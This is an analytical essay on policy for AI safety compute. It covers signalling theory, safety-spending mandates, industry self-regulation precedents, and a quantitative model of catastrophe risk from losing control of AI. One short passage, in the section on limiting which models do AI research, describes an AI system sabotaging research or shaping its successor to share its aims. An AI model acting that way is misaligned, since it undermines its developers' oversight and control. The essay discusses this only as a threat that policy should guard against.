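Any set-aside between 10 and 20 percent lets outsiders tell the two developers apart. Outsiders learn no more at 19 percent than at 11, though the careful developer spends much more. In Spence's example, anything above the minimum is wasted, but extra safety compute might produce useful research.

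The result depends on the careless developer facing a higher cost, which may not happen. If the careless developer can relabel existing work to meet half of any share it reports, its cost falls to $100 million per reported point, the same as the careful developer's, and no share distinguishes the two. A developer with many spare chips would also find a high share cheap, whether or not it was careful. Spence points out that a characteristic can be a signal for some kinds of job and not for others, and a large set-aside may be better evidence of a company's wealth than of its caution.

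A promise to spend is weaker evidence than spending, because the developer benefits from the announcement before it spends anything. Spence left reputation out of his model because most job applicants appear in the market too rarely to build one. There are few leading AI developers, and they often make public promises, so one known for keeping its word could be believed before it spends anything, provided outsiders can detect broken promises. OpenAI had already disbanded its Superalignment team when the press reported that the team never got its promised compute.

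### What a mandate takes away

If the law requires every developer to spend 15 percent, both developers in the example will spend that much, and outsiders can no longer tell them apart. Outsiders can identify the careful one only if it spends more than the law requires.

With a floor of 15 percent, the careful developer now has to set aside a larger share to stand out. The careless developer already has to pay for the first 15 points, so it would gain by matching any share up to 25 percent. At that share, the extra 10 points would cost it the full $2 billion. The shares that separate the two developers are therefore between 25 and 35 percent.

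Even a floor well below what a careful developer spends makes it harder for that developer to stand out. Suppose it spends 12 percent without a law, enough to distinguish it from a careless rival that spends nothing. If a law requires 5 percent, the rival can match the careful developer by spending another 7 percent, or $1.4 billion, which is less than the reputation is worth. The careful developer would then have to spend at least 15 percent or stop trying to stand out. India's most generous companies may have faced a similar choice when the law required everyone to give 2 percent, and on average they cut back.

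The reward for standing out could also shrink. If customers consider 15 percent enough, they may pay little extra for a developer that does more. If the additional reputation were worth only $500 million, the careful developer could separate itself with as little as 2.5 extra percentage points. But outsiders would have trouble measuring such a small gap, and a rival could easily produce it by relabelling.

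For some purposes this loss of information doesn't matter. Someone who worries about the least careful developer may prefer a floor, which raises that developer's spending, over a signal that only identifies it. A regulator could preserve some of the signal by publishing each developer's audited share instead of only reporting that it complied.

### Structures built to be seen

A more sceptical view is that companies create safety programmes mainly because outsiders expect them. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt formal structures, such as departments and written procedures, partly to look legitimate, and keep them separate from daily work. An AI developer could have a safety budget, a head of safety and an annual safety report, yet let none of them affect when it releases models.

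In the early 1990s, Lauren Edelman made a related argument about American employers and civil rights law. The law banned discrimination but was vague about what counted as compliance. Employers responded by creating visible structures, such as anti-discrimination offices and grievance procedures, that showed attention to the law whether or not they changed how they treated workers. A compute floor with a vague definition of safety would similarly let developers show attention to safety without changing much else.

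The American chemical industry provides a test. Its reputation fell sharply in the 1980s, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry dropped from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989 the main trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to join.

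The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes prescribed practices but not the results companies had to achieve. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it chose by how much, and it could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

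King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996. They used federally required reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

When the programme began, its members polluted more than comparable companies. They were also larger and better known, much as Edelman had found that more visible organisations were more likely to adopt grievance procedures. Members did not have to cut pollution by any particular amount, and the companies with the worst records had the most to gain from the programme's reputation, which is roughly the opposite of what Spence's condition requires. Outsiders who took membership as a sign that a company was clean would have been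 wrong more often than right.

Members also improved more slowly than non-members after 1990. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members might also have appeared to pollute more because they reported their emissions more carefully. The evidence that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement is therefore weak, but none of the tests showed that it helped them improve.

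The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and it improved faster after the programme began. But the acceleration came from non-members, while members improved no faster than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public pressure at the companies outside it. They also describe how membership could act as a "smoke screen". Outsiders can learn from the different ways companies respond to public pressure, but a shared code makes the companies look alike.

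### Sixteen companies and eight promises

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and research their risks. Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two people scored each company independently and agreed on about three quarters of the answers. The whole team settled the rest.

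| Company or group | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Average of all 16 | 53% |
| Apple | 13% |

Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. They averaged 17 percent if Palantir, which doesn't appear to develop leading models, gets no marks by default, and 23 percent if it gets full marks. Similar defaults raised other scores. For example, Anthropic got 4 of its 24 points for marking AI-generated images and sound, although its models produced neither.

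A high score shows that a company published evidence of relevant activity, but not that it kept an expensive promise. Wang and colleagues gave a point for advancing AI safety research regardless of how much the company spent. OpenAI earned that point for its Preparedness Framework, a policy for assessing dangerous capabilities, and Nvidia earned it for a toolkit for building safer chatbots. OpenAI got the top score even though it had disbanded its Superalignment team earlier in 2024. The method excluded press reports and leaks, so reports that the team had been refused compute could not affect the result.

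The opposite mistake is also possible, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly. A company could keep a promise without leaving any evidence for the scorers. This is especially likely with security, where disclosure might help an attacker.

The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to what the White House wanted. One of their recommendations is that companies report whether they did anything differently because of a commitment, and whether a safety floor binds depends on the same baseline question.

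### How large are the announcements?

Several companies have announced money or compute for outside safety research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched a fund of more than $10 million in October 2023. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), philanthropies provided part of the money, and the forum considered the fund important to meeting a White House commitment on finding vulnerabilities. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund set up by the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. In October, CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* reported a donation of compute worth $50 million a year for five years.

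The table compares these amounts with the developers' compute bills given earlier, about $7 billion for OpenAI in 2024 and $8.95 billion for Anthropic in the first half of 2026.

| Announcement | Amount | Equivalent compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum fund | Over $10 million | About half a day at OpenAI in 2024 |
| OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project | $7.5 million | About nine hours at OpenAI in 2024 |
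| Nvidia's donation to UK research | $50 million a year | About one day at Anthropic in early 2026 |

Nvidia's figure is the value of the compute, not cash, and the company may spend less than that to provide it. Nvidia will provide the compute through partner cloud companies in Britain, so the donation may also encourage researchers to keep using its chips. A supplier with no particular interest in safety could find such a donation worthwhile.

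None of these amounts would distinguish a careful company from a careless one. In the earlier example, a careless developer would pay $10 million for even 1 percent of a reputation worth $2 billion, because that 1 percent is worth $20 million.

The money can still matter a great deal to its recipients. The Alignment Project typically gives a research team between £50,000 and £1 million. OpenAI says it has no influence over which projects are chosen, so the fund can support work that OpenAI would not have picked. A small grant to an independent group may produce more useful research than a large internal project, but outsiders would have to judge that by the research rather than the amount announced.

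### What a public number is good for

People who defend public set-asides can accept most of this and still want developers to announce them, because outsiders can then ask about a specific number. Journalists and senators could press OpenAI on its 20 percent pledge, and they would have had much less to ask about a promise to take safety seriously. The company's answers were vague, but the original figure made that easier to see.

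A specific number might also matter in court, because consumer-protection and securities laws can penalise companies for misleading customers or investors. But no court appears to have enforced a promise about safety spending. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 using a consumer-protection approach, but over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. A promise to spend "at least 20 percent" of an undefined total would probably be hard to enforce, because a court would first have to decide what the promise meant.

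Programmes can also change companies from within. King and Lenox describe how Responsible Care was supposed to do this without penalties, by embarrassing slow companies in front of other chief executives, spreading new values and helping members learn from each other. They cite Jennifer Nash and Jennifer Howard's study of 16 facilities, which found that Responsible Care had the most influence at companies that already had an environmental programme. At an AI developer, a set-aside could similarly give an existing safety team more staff and a stronger claim on resources. Some of the new staff might stay and keep arguing for safety after executives had lost interest in the set-aside.

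Responsible Care changed after its early failures. By 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to a spokesman quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report had credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. King is not a neutral judge of his own research, but it is plausible that a weak public standard improved because researchers could show it wasn't working.

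Outsiders could test the programme's claim only because a separate law made factories report their emissions and the government supplied the data. AI developers have made claims about safety spending, but outsiders have no comparable data to test them with.

### When reassurance delays a law

A set-aside could do harm by persuading legislators that they don't need to act. The trade association behind Responsible Care was founded in 1872 to protect its members from damaging regulation. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, notes that some saw Responsible Care as an attempt to head off new rules after Bhopal. The White House commitments were meant to last until regulations on the same issues came into force, so the companies at least acknowledged that laws might replace the commitments.

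The harm from a delay depends on what the law would have achieved. Suppose that without a voluntary pledge, a legislature would pass a law in two years that adds 10 units of safety work a year. Suppose also that the pledge adds 2 units a year until the law takes effect.

| Over five years | Units of safety work added |
|---|---|
| Law after two years, no pledge | 30 |
| Pledge, and the law arrives on time | 34 |
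| Pledge, and the law arrives six months late | 30 |
| Pledge, and the law arrives a year late | 26 |
| Pledge, and no law would have passed anyway | 10 |

In this example, a delay of only six months cancels the pledge's whole benefit. If the pledge added nothing, any delay would be a loss. But if the legislature was never going to act, even a modest pledge is better than nothing.

There is little direct evidence on how often reassurance delays laws, and voluntary measures can also make legislation easier. Anthropic published a safety framework voluntarily in 2023, before SB 53 required the largest developers to have one. Legislators could see that companies were able to write such documents, which made it harder to call the requirement impractical. The White House Accord could delay later laws or make them easier to pass.

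Developers can reduce the risk by telling legislators plainly what a pledge doesn't cover, and by supporting a law that would make rivals do the same. Under Spence's condition, though, that support is informative only if a careless developer would lose too much by imitating it. Such a developer would give up almost nothing by endorsing regulation in general, but much more by endorsing a specific bill that would soon force it to move a tenth of its compute.

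## Would a floor that binds make AI safer?

Whether a binding floor lowers risk depends a good deal on which uses lose compute. A developer could meet a 25 percent safety floor by cutting only the compute that serves customers, without slowing its capability research. The AI Futures Project's plan rules this out, because its floors for customers and safety together leave only 5 percent for capability research.

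Gan's model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* can be used to compare these cases. Its main assumptions about danger come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so its results depend on those assumptions and are not forecasts.

### How the model works

The model covers the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The developer's compute doubles every six months, and the developer uses 50 percent of it for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers.

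The speed of capability research rises with the square root of the compute it gets. If the developer halves the share of its compute that goes to this research, it finishes about four months later. The delay would be seven and a half months if compute didn't grow, but it is shorter because the slowed developer has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

Safety research builds a stock of knowledge that protects against every later model. At the 5 percent share, a month of it removes 8.3 percent of all the danger still to come. If s is the safety share, the speed of learning compared with that starting point is

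y = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 5%)

Raising the safety share of compute fivefold, from 5 to 25 percent, speeds up learning by only 62 percent. Half of the learning at the 5 percent share needs no dedicated compute, because a developer learns some things by studying models already in use. The other half grows with dedicated compute, but with diminishing returns.

The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Running a dangerous model adds some risk every month, and building a stronger one adds risk with each step forward. Let h be the monthly danger from running the current model, k the danger from one unit of progress, v the speed of progress, and S the stock of safety knowledge. The danger in any month is then

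(h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Adding this up over the whole run-up gives H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan chooses h and k so that the chance is 75 percent at the starting split and three quarters of H falls in the second half of capability progress. He sets the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause at the start would lower the chance to 40 percent. Both percentages come from the AI Futures Project, but the group gave 40 percent for a cap on risk, and Gan chose to treat it as the effect of a pause.

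A regulator then tries to make the chance of catastrophe as low as possible while limiting how much customers lose. In the main case, customers can lose up to 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the run-up, or about two months' worth. Gan assumes that the value of these services rises with the square root of customers' compute, so the first units taken from them reduce that value the least.

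### What the extra compute buys

If capability research stays at 50 percent, this limit allows a constant safety share of 14.8 percent, taken from the customers' share. That lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 58 percent.

The regulator can lower it to 51 percent for the same loss of services by using the safety compute early. The best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of all compute in safety and returns to 5 percent halfway through capability progress. A simpler schedule, with about 26 percent in safety for the first 12 months and 5 percent for the last six, lowers it to 52 percent. Early cuts hurt customers less because there is less compute to lose and the models are weaker, and the knowledge gained provides protection from then on.

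Many people would consider a starting point of 75 percent far too high. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent for comparable outcomes, and he repeats the exercise starting from 25 percent. The constant safety share then gives about 16 percent and the early schedule about 14 percent. The reduction is smaller in percentage points than from 75 percent, but proportionally larger.

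The early schedule conflicts with proposals that start low and rise. The AI Futures Project would begin at about 5 percent so that regulators can test the publication rules, and ptd's proposal would require nothing until models reach a certain score. Both proposals could still fit Gan's model if the low phase ended before AI could automate software engineering, which is when the model's timeline begins.

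Putting other splits into Gan's equations shows how much depends on who pays.

| Case | Research | Safety | Customers | Months to finish | Chance, starting from 75% | Chance, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting split | 50% | 5% | 45% | 18 | 75% | 25% |
| 25% safety floor, customers pay | 50% | 25% | 25% | 18 | 46% | 12% |
| 25% safety floor, research pays | 30% | 25% | 45% | 21 | 36% | 9% |
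| Research cut, no extra safety | 5% | 5% | 90% | 33 | 40% | 10% |
| Both of the AI Futures Project's floors | 5% | 25% | 70% | 33 | 12% | 3% |

Cutting research to 5 percent of compute, without adding any safety compute, does slightly more good than a 25 percent safety floor taken from the compute that serves customers. The cut gives the developer's safety teams 33 months to learn instead of 18, although they learn more slowly. Combining the two does much more good than either alone.

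But the combined floors delay the finish by 15 months, and the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need only about a year to catch up with a halted American frontier. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses a version of the floors that gives research 7.7 percent, which makes the delay exactly 12 months.

### How fragile the numbers are

Gan assumes perfect enforcement, with a single developer that divides its compute exactly as the regulator requires. Rivals appear only as a limit on how much delay is acceptable. If customers instead give up 20 percentage points of compute to meet a 25 percent floor, but only a third of that reaches real safety research, the chance of catastrophe is 62 percent rather than 46 percent.

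The productivity of safety research matters even more, and nobody has measured it. Gan varies it while holding each model's dangers constant. The table compares his starting split with one that gives safety 14.5 percent by reducing the share for customers.

| Productivity of safety research | Chance with 5% in safety | Chance with 14.5% in safety |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of what he assumes | 98% | 97% |
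| Half | 94% | 88% |
| As assumed | 75% | 58% |
| One and a half times | 51% | 31% |

A floor of this size does little good if safety research is weak, which is also when the danger is greatest. Someone who thinks current safety research teaches us almost nothing about much stronger models should therefore expect little benefit from a floor that doesn't limit capability research.

The model also includes danger only until the developer reaches the final system, on the assumption that this system can help make its successors safe if it is still under control. If a quarter of the danger from running the final system remained at that point and then faded as safety research continued, the chance of catastrophe would be 96 percent at the starting split and 85 percent with the larger safety share.

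### When capability research should pay

Moving a point of compute to safety from capability research reduces danger about 25 percent more than moving it from serving customers, because stronger models arrive later and safety teams have more time to prepare for them. But customers then wait longer for better models, and for the compute that the developer could give them once it no longer needed to do capability research.

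Gan finds that the better source of compute for safety depends on how much of this freed compute customers could use. If they could use all of it, their share would jump to 95 percent at the finish, so a delay would take a lot of service from them. Taking compute from research would then yield about a quarter less safety per unit of lost service than taking it from customers. If customers could use no more than their original 45 percent, taking it from research would yield about a third more. The two sources yield the same safety per unit of lost service when customers could use 63.5 percent.

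The larger the safety share, the stronger the case for taking its compute from research, because each further unit taken from customers hurts them more. Once customers have lost about 30 percent of their services, taking compute from research does less harm, even if customers could use all the freed compute. A 25 percent floor taken from customers' compute throughout the run-up would cut their services by about 25 percent, close to that point.

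The answer also changes if research already has a large share of compute. Gan finds that if the share is above 64 percent, compute for extra safety should come from research, regardless of what customers could use later. In the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending went to purposes other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes from those accounts that the compute should come from research. But that figure also includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so he can't rule out that research's true share was below 64 percent.

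A developer facing only a safety floor would not make this comparison. If Gan is right that Anthropic values research compute above the sales it displaces, the company would tend to protect research and ration customers further, in cases where he thinks it should do the opposite. A government that wants the compute for safety to come out of research therefore has to write a rule that either protects customers' share or caps research.

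### When safety work speeds up capabilities

A regulator has to set a floor before it knows how safety research will turn out. Gan lists 13 possibilities and looks for the fixed split with the smallest worst-case shortfall relative to what a fully informed regulator would have chosen. As long as safety research doesn't advance capabilities, this split does almost as well as the informed choice. With the 11.5 percent limit on lost services, it is never more than 0.15 percentage points worse.

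Capability spillovers do much more harm. Gan assumes that each unit of safety compute speeds up capability research as much as a fifth of a unit spent directly on that research. In the worst case, the fixed split then leaves the chance of catastrophe nearly 6 percentage points higher than an informed regulator could have achieved.

Most of this loss is a missed opportunity to move more compute into safety. With a safety share of 14.5 percent, the spillover itself raises the chance only from 58.0 to 58.7 percent. But it also brings customers better models sooner, so they lose less than the limit allows. A regulator who knew this would have raised the safety share and lowered the chance to about 53 percent.

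Spillovers weaken the rule more directly when its purpose is to slow research. The AI Futures Project assumes that the 25 percent set aside for safety would help capabilities as much as another 5 percent in research, which is the same ratio of one fifth. With both floors in place, adding this spillover to Gan's equations shortens the time to finish from 33 months to 28 and raises the chance of catastrophe from 12 percent to 19 percent.

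### When a floor makes things worse

Moving compute from capability research to safety research can even increase risk if the safety research produces nothing useful. Capability progress slows, so the developer runs each dangerous model for longer before replacing it, and nobody is better prepared for the next one. If a model carries a 1 percent risk each month, running it for six months instead of four adds about 2 percentage points of risk.

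Gan shows that this happens whenever safety research produces no knowledge and running models is itself dangerous. If customers had given up the compute instead, they would have lost services and the danger would have stayed the same.

A binding floor does harm only if safety research is nearly useless. Even if that research is a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, extra safety compute lowers the danger whichever source it is taken from, although taking it from customers then works better. A complete pause differs from a steady cut because chips accumulate during the pause. The developer later passes through the dangerous stages faster, so an early pause can lower the total danger even if nobody learns anything.

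### How much is worth spending

Economists estimate that society should spend very large sums to avoid an AI catastrophe. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) cites Charles Jones's estimate, from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is worthwhile. For the United States, that is roughly $300 billion a year. At Anthropic's spending rate in early 2026, setting aside a quarter of its compute for safety would cost about $4.5 billion a year, so ten developers of that size would together spend less than a sixth of Jones's minimum.

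*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a higher figure. It finds that a planner acting for everyone's benefit would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to remove the risk, even using AI experts' lowest estimates of that risk. This figure is for removing the risk entirely, which no amount of safety research can guarantee. A floor that removed a tenth of the risk might be worth about a tenth as much, which is still far more than the proposed floors would cost.

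These estimates make it hard to argue that a floor of a quarter would be too expensive for society, but they don't show that the compute would achieve anything. Benefits to everyone else also don't reduce the cost to a company that pays for the whole floor.

Gan notes that Jones ends by asking whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research. A tax would raise money for salaries and outside researchers as well as for compute. It would also make compute more expensive, which could change how carefully developers behave.

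Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied that effect. In their model, rival developers buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning the race but can also make its system harder to keep safe. They measure safety as the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster:

safety = constant × (safety compute)^α × (performance compute)^(−θβ)

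Here α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If the price of compute rises for identical developers, safety improves only when θβ is greater than α. In that case, buying more compute for both safety and performance makes a system less safe, so anything that leads developers to buy less makes it safer.

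Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2. Doubling both kinds of compute then multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by 0.71, so odds of 9 to 1 fall to about 6.4 to 1, and a tax that discouraged buying the extra compute would help. If θ were 0.5 instead, doubling both would improve the odds, and the tax would do harm.

A floor avoids this uncertainty because it changes how developers divide compute rather than how much they buy. A higher safety share improves the odds whether α or θβ is larger, provided better performance doesn't make safety easier. With total compute fixed and θ at 2, raising the share from 5 to 25 percent multiplies the odds by about 2.8. But the model leaves out customers, so all the extra safety compute comes from performance work.

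Jensen and colleagues also found that, in their model, a modest subsidy for a developer only somewhat more careful than its rivals often lowers safety, because the rivals become less careful to keep up. A subsidy large enough to put one developer beyond competition can make disaster very unlikely, since that developer no longer needs to hurry. They checked these claims numerically at many chosen values but did not prove them, and developers in the model choose their spending only once.

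### Are inputs the wrong target?

A good objection to any floor is that it controls how much money or compute goes into safety research, while the public cares about the results. A developer that meets the floor gets no credit for choosing a safer but less efficient training method, or for withdrawing a model it catches misbehaving. The floor also gives it no reason to do either if the danger suddenly rises.

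The AI Futures Project adds that a constant limit on research compute slows progress at the wrong time. In Gan's equations, cutting research from 50 to 5 percent of compute lengthens the first half of capability progress from 15 months to 29, but the second half only from three months to four. Nearly all the extra time comes while models are relatively weak. The group would rather have it later, when mistakes are more dangerous and the models can help with safety research.

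Gan's results give some reason to value the early months anyway. In *Risk Ceilings*, he examines a 12-month pause during which the developer moves its research compute to safety. Pausing at the start of the run-up reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent, and no later start does better. Waiting is noticeably better only if safety research becomes more productive as models improve and much of the early knowledge stops being useful. If productivity triples and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to pause is around month nine, which results in a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start.

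People disagree about when a floor should start partly because they disagree about whether lessons from today's models will still apply to much stronger ones. If they will, there is a strong case for a floor that starts early.

### A ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project would prefer a rule that caps risk directly, if a government could carry it out well. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk each company poses in the coming period, and the government would require the company to keep that risk below a limit, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. Each company could choose how to meet the limit.

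Even this limit is loose, because three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months would face a combined risk of about 42 percent. The group points out that American aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

If safety research is less productive than expected, a floor allows more risk, while a ceiling makes the developer wait. In Gan's scenario, halving the assumed productivity raises the chance of catastrophe under the AI Futures Project's two floors from 12 percent to 56 percent, and the developer still finishes in month 33. To meet a ceiling, the developer needs enough safety knowledge to cut the final system's danger by a factor of 57. Even with all compute devoted to safety, this takes at least 17 months at the assumed productivity and at least 34 months at half of it.

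A ceiling therefore protects the public better than a floor if safety turns out to be difficult, but only if the assessors can estimate the danger. Nobody has a tested way to tell a 1 percent monthly risk from a 3 percent one, and companies would have an incentive to argue for the lower number. The AI Futures Project also warns that a government could use such judgements to punish a company it disliked.

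### A limit on which models do AI research

Another of the group's proposals would let developers use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This would delay the point at which an AI system could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its aims. The limit would have little effect unless AI was speeding up AI research quickly, so people who doubt that this will happen soon would have less reason to oppose it.

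Nine months may not be enough for a large slowdown. In Gan's scenario, developers would have to use models 21 months old to delay the finish by a year. Auditors would also have to decide when a model is helping with AI research, which could be hard if the same system writes code for every part of the company.

The limit doesn't produce any safety research, and it could hinder some, because safety researchers would also lose access to the newest models. The AI Futures Project suggests that a government could exempt safety work done on the compute that counts toward a published safety floor, and ban safety research on the rest of the compute. The floor would then make the exemption easier to police.

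### Liability and insurance

A government could instead make developers pay for the harm they cause and leave them to decide how to prevent it. Auditors would not have to classify research in advance. For harms that are fairly common and not too large, this has advantages over a floor, because a developer would look for the cheapest precautions that work, whether or not they used any compute.

A developer couldn't pay for a catastrophe in full, though. Suppose it has $130 billion, about what Anthropic held in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, and runs a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $1.3 billion, or 13 percent. If people lost control of AI altogether, courts might no longer exist to award damages.

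Compulsory insurance could help if insurers charged careful developers less, because the developer would pay for its risk before anything went wrong. But insurers usually set prices from past losses, and there are none for this kind of event. Insurers would have to rely on the same uncertain estimates that a risk ceiling requires, and they would run out of money in a large enough disaster too.

### The case for counting inputs

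Defenders of floors can reply that an auditor can count compute. The AI Futures Project makes this case even though it prefers a well-run ceiling. A fixed share applies to every leading developer equally, so an official can't easily use it against one of them. A company could still bribe an inspector to ignore forbidden research, but investigators could compare the inspector's report with the company's records. It would be much harder to prove that an assessor had dishonestly lowered a risk estimate from 3 percent to 1 percent.

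This reply works better for an external inference floor than for a safety floor, because a safety floor can withstand pressure only as well as the rule that defines safety research.

A government could keep a modest safety floor even once it could enforce a ceiling on risk. The AI Futures Project worries that monthly risk limits would give companies little reason to fund research that might take years to produce results, because that research wouldn't lower next month's risk estimate. A floor could protect some of this work, provided the rule reserved part of the safety compute for it so that developers couldn't use it all to pass the next assessment.
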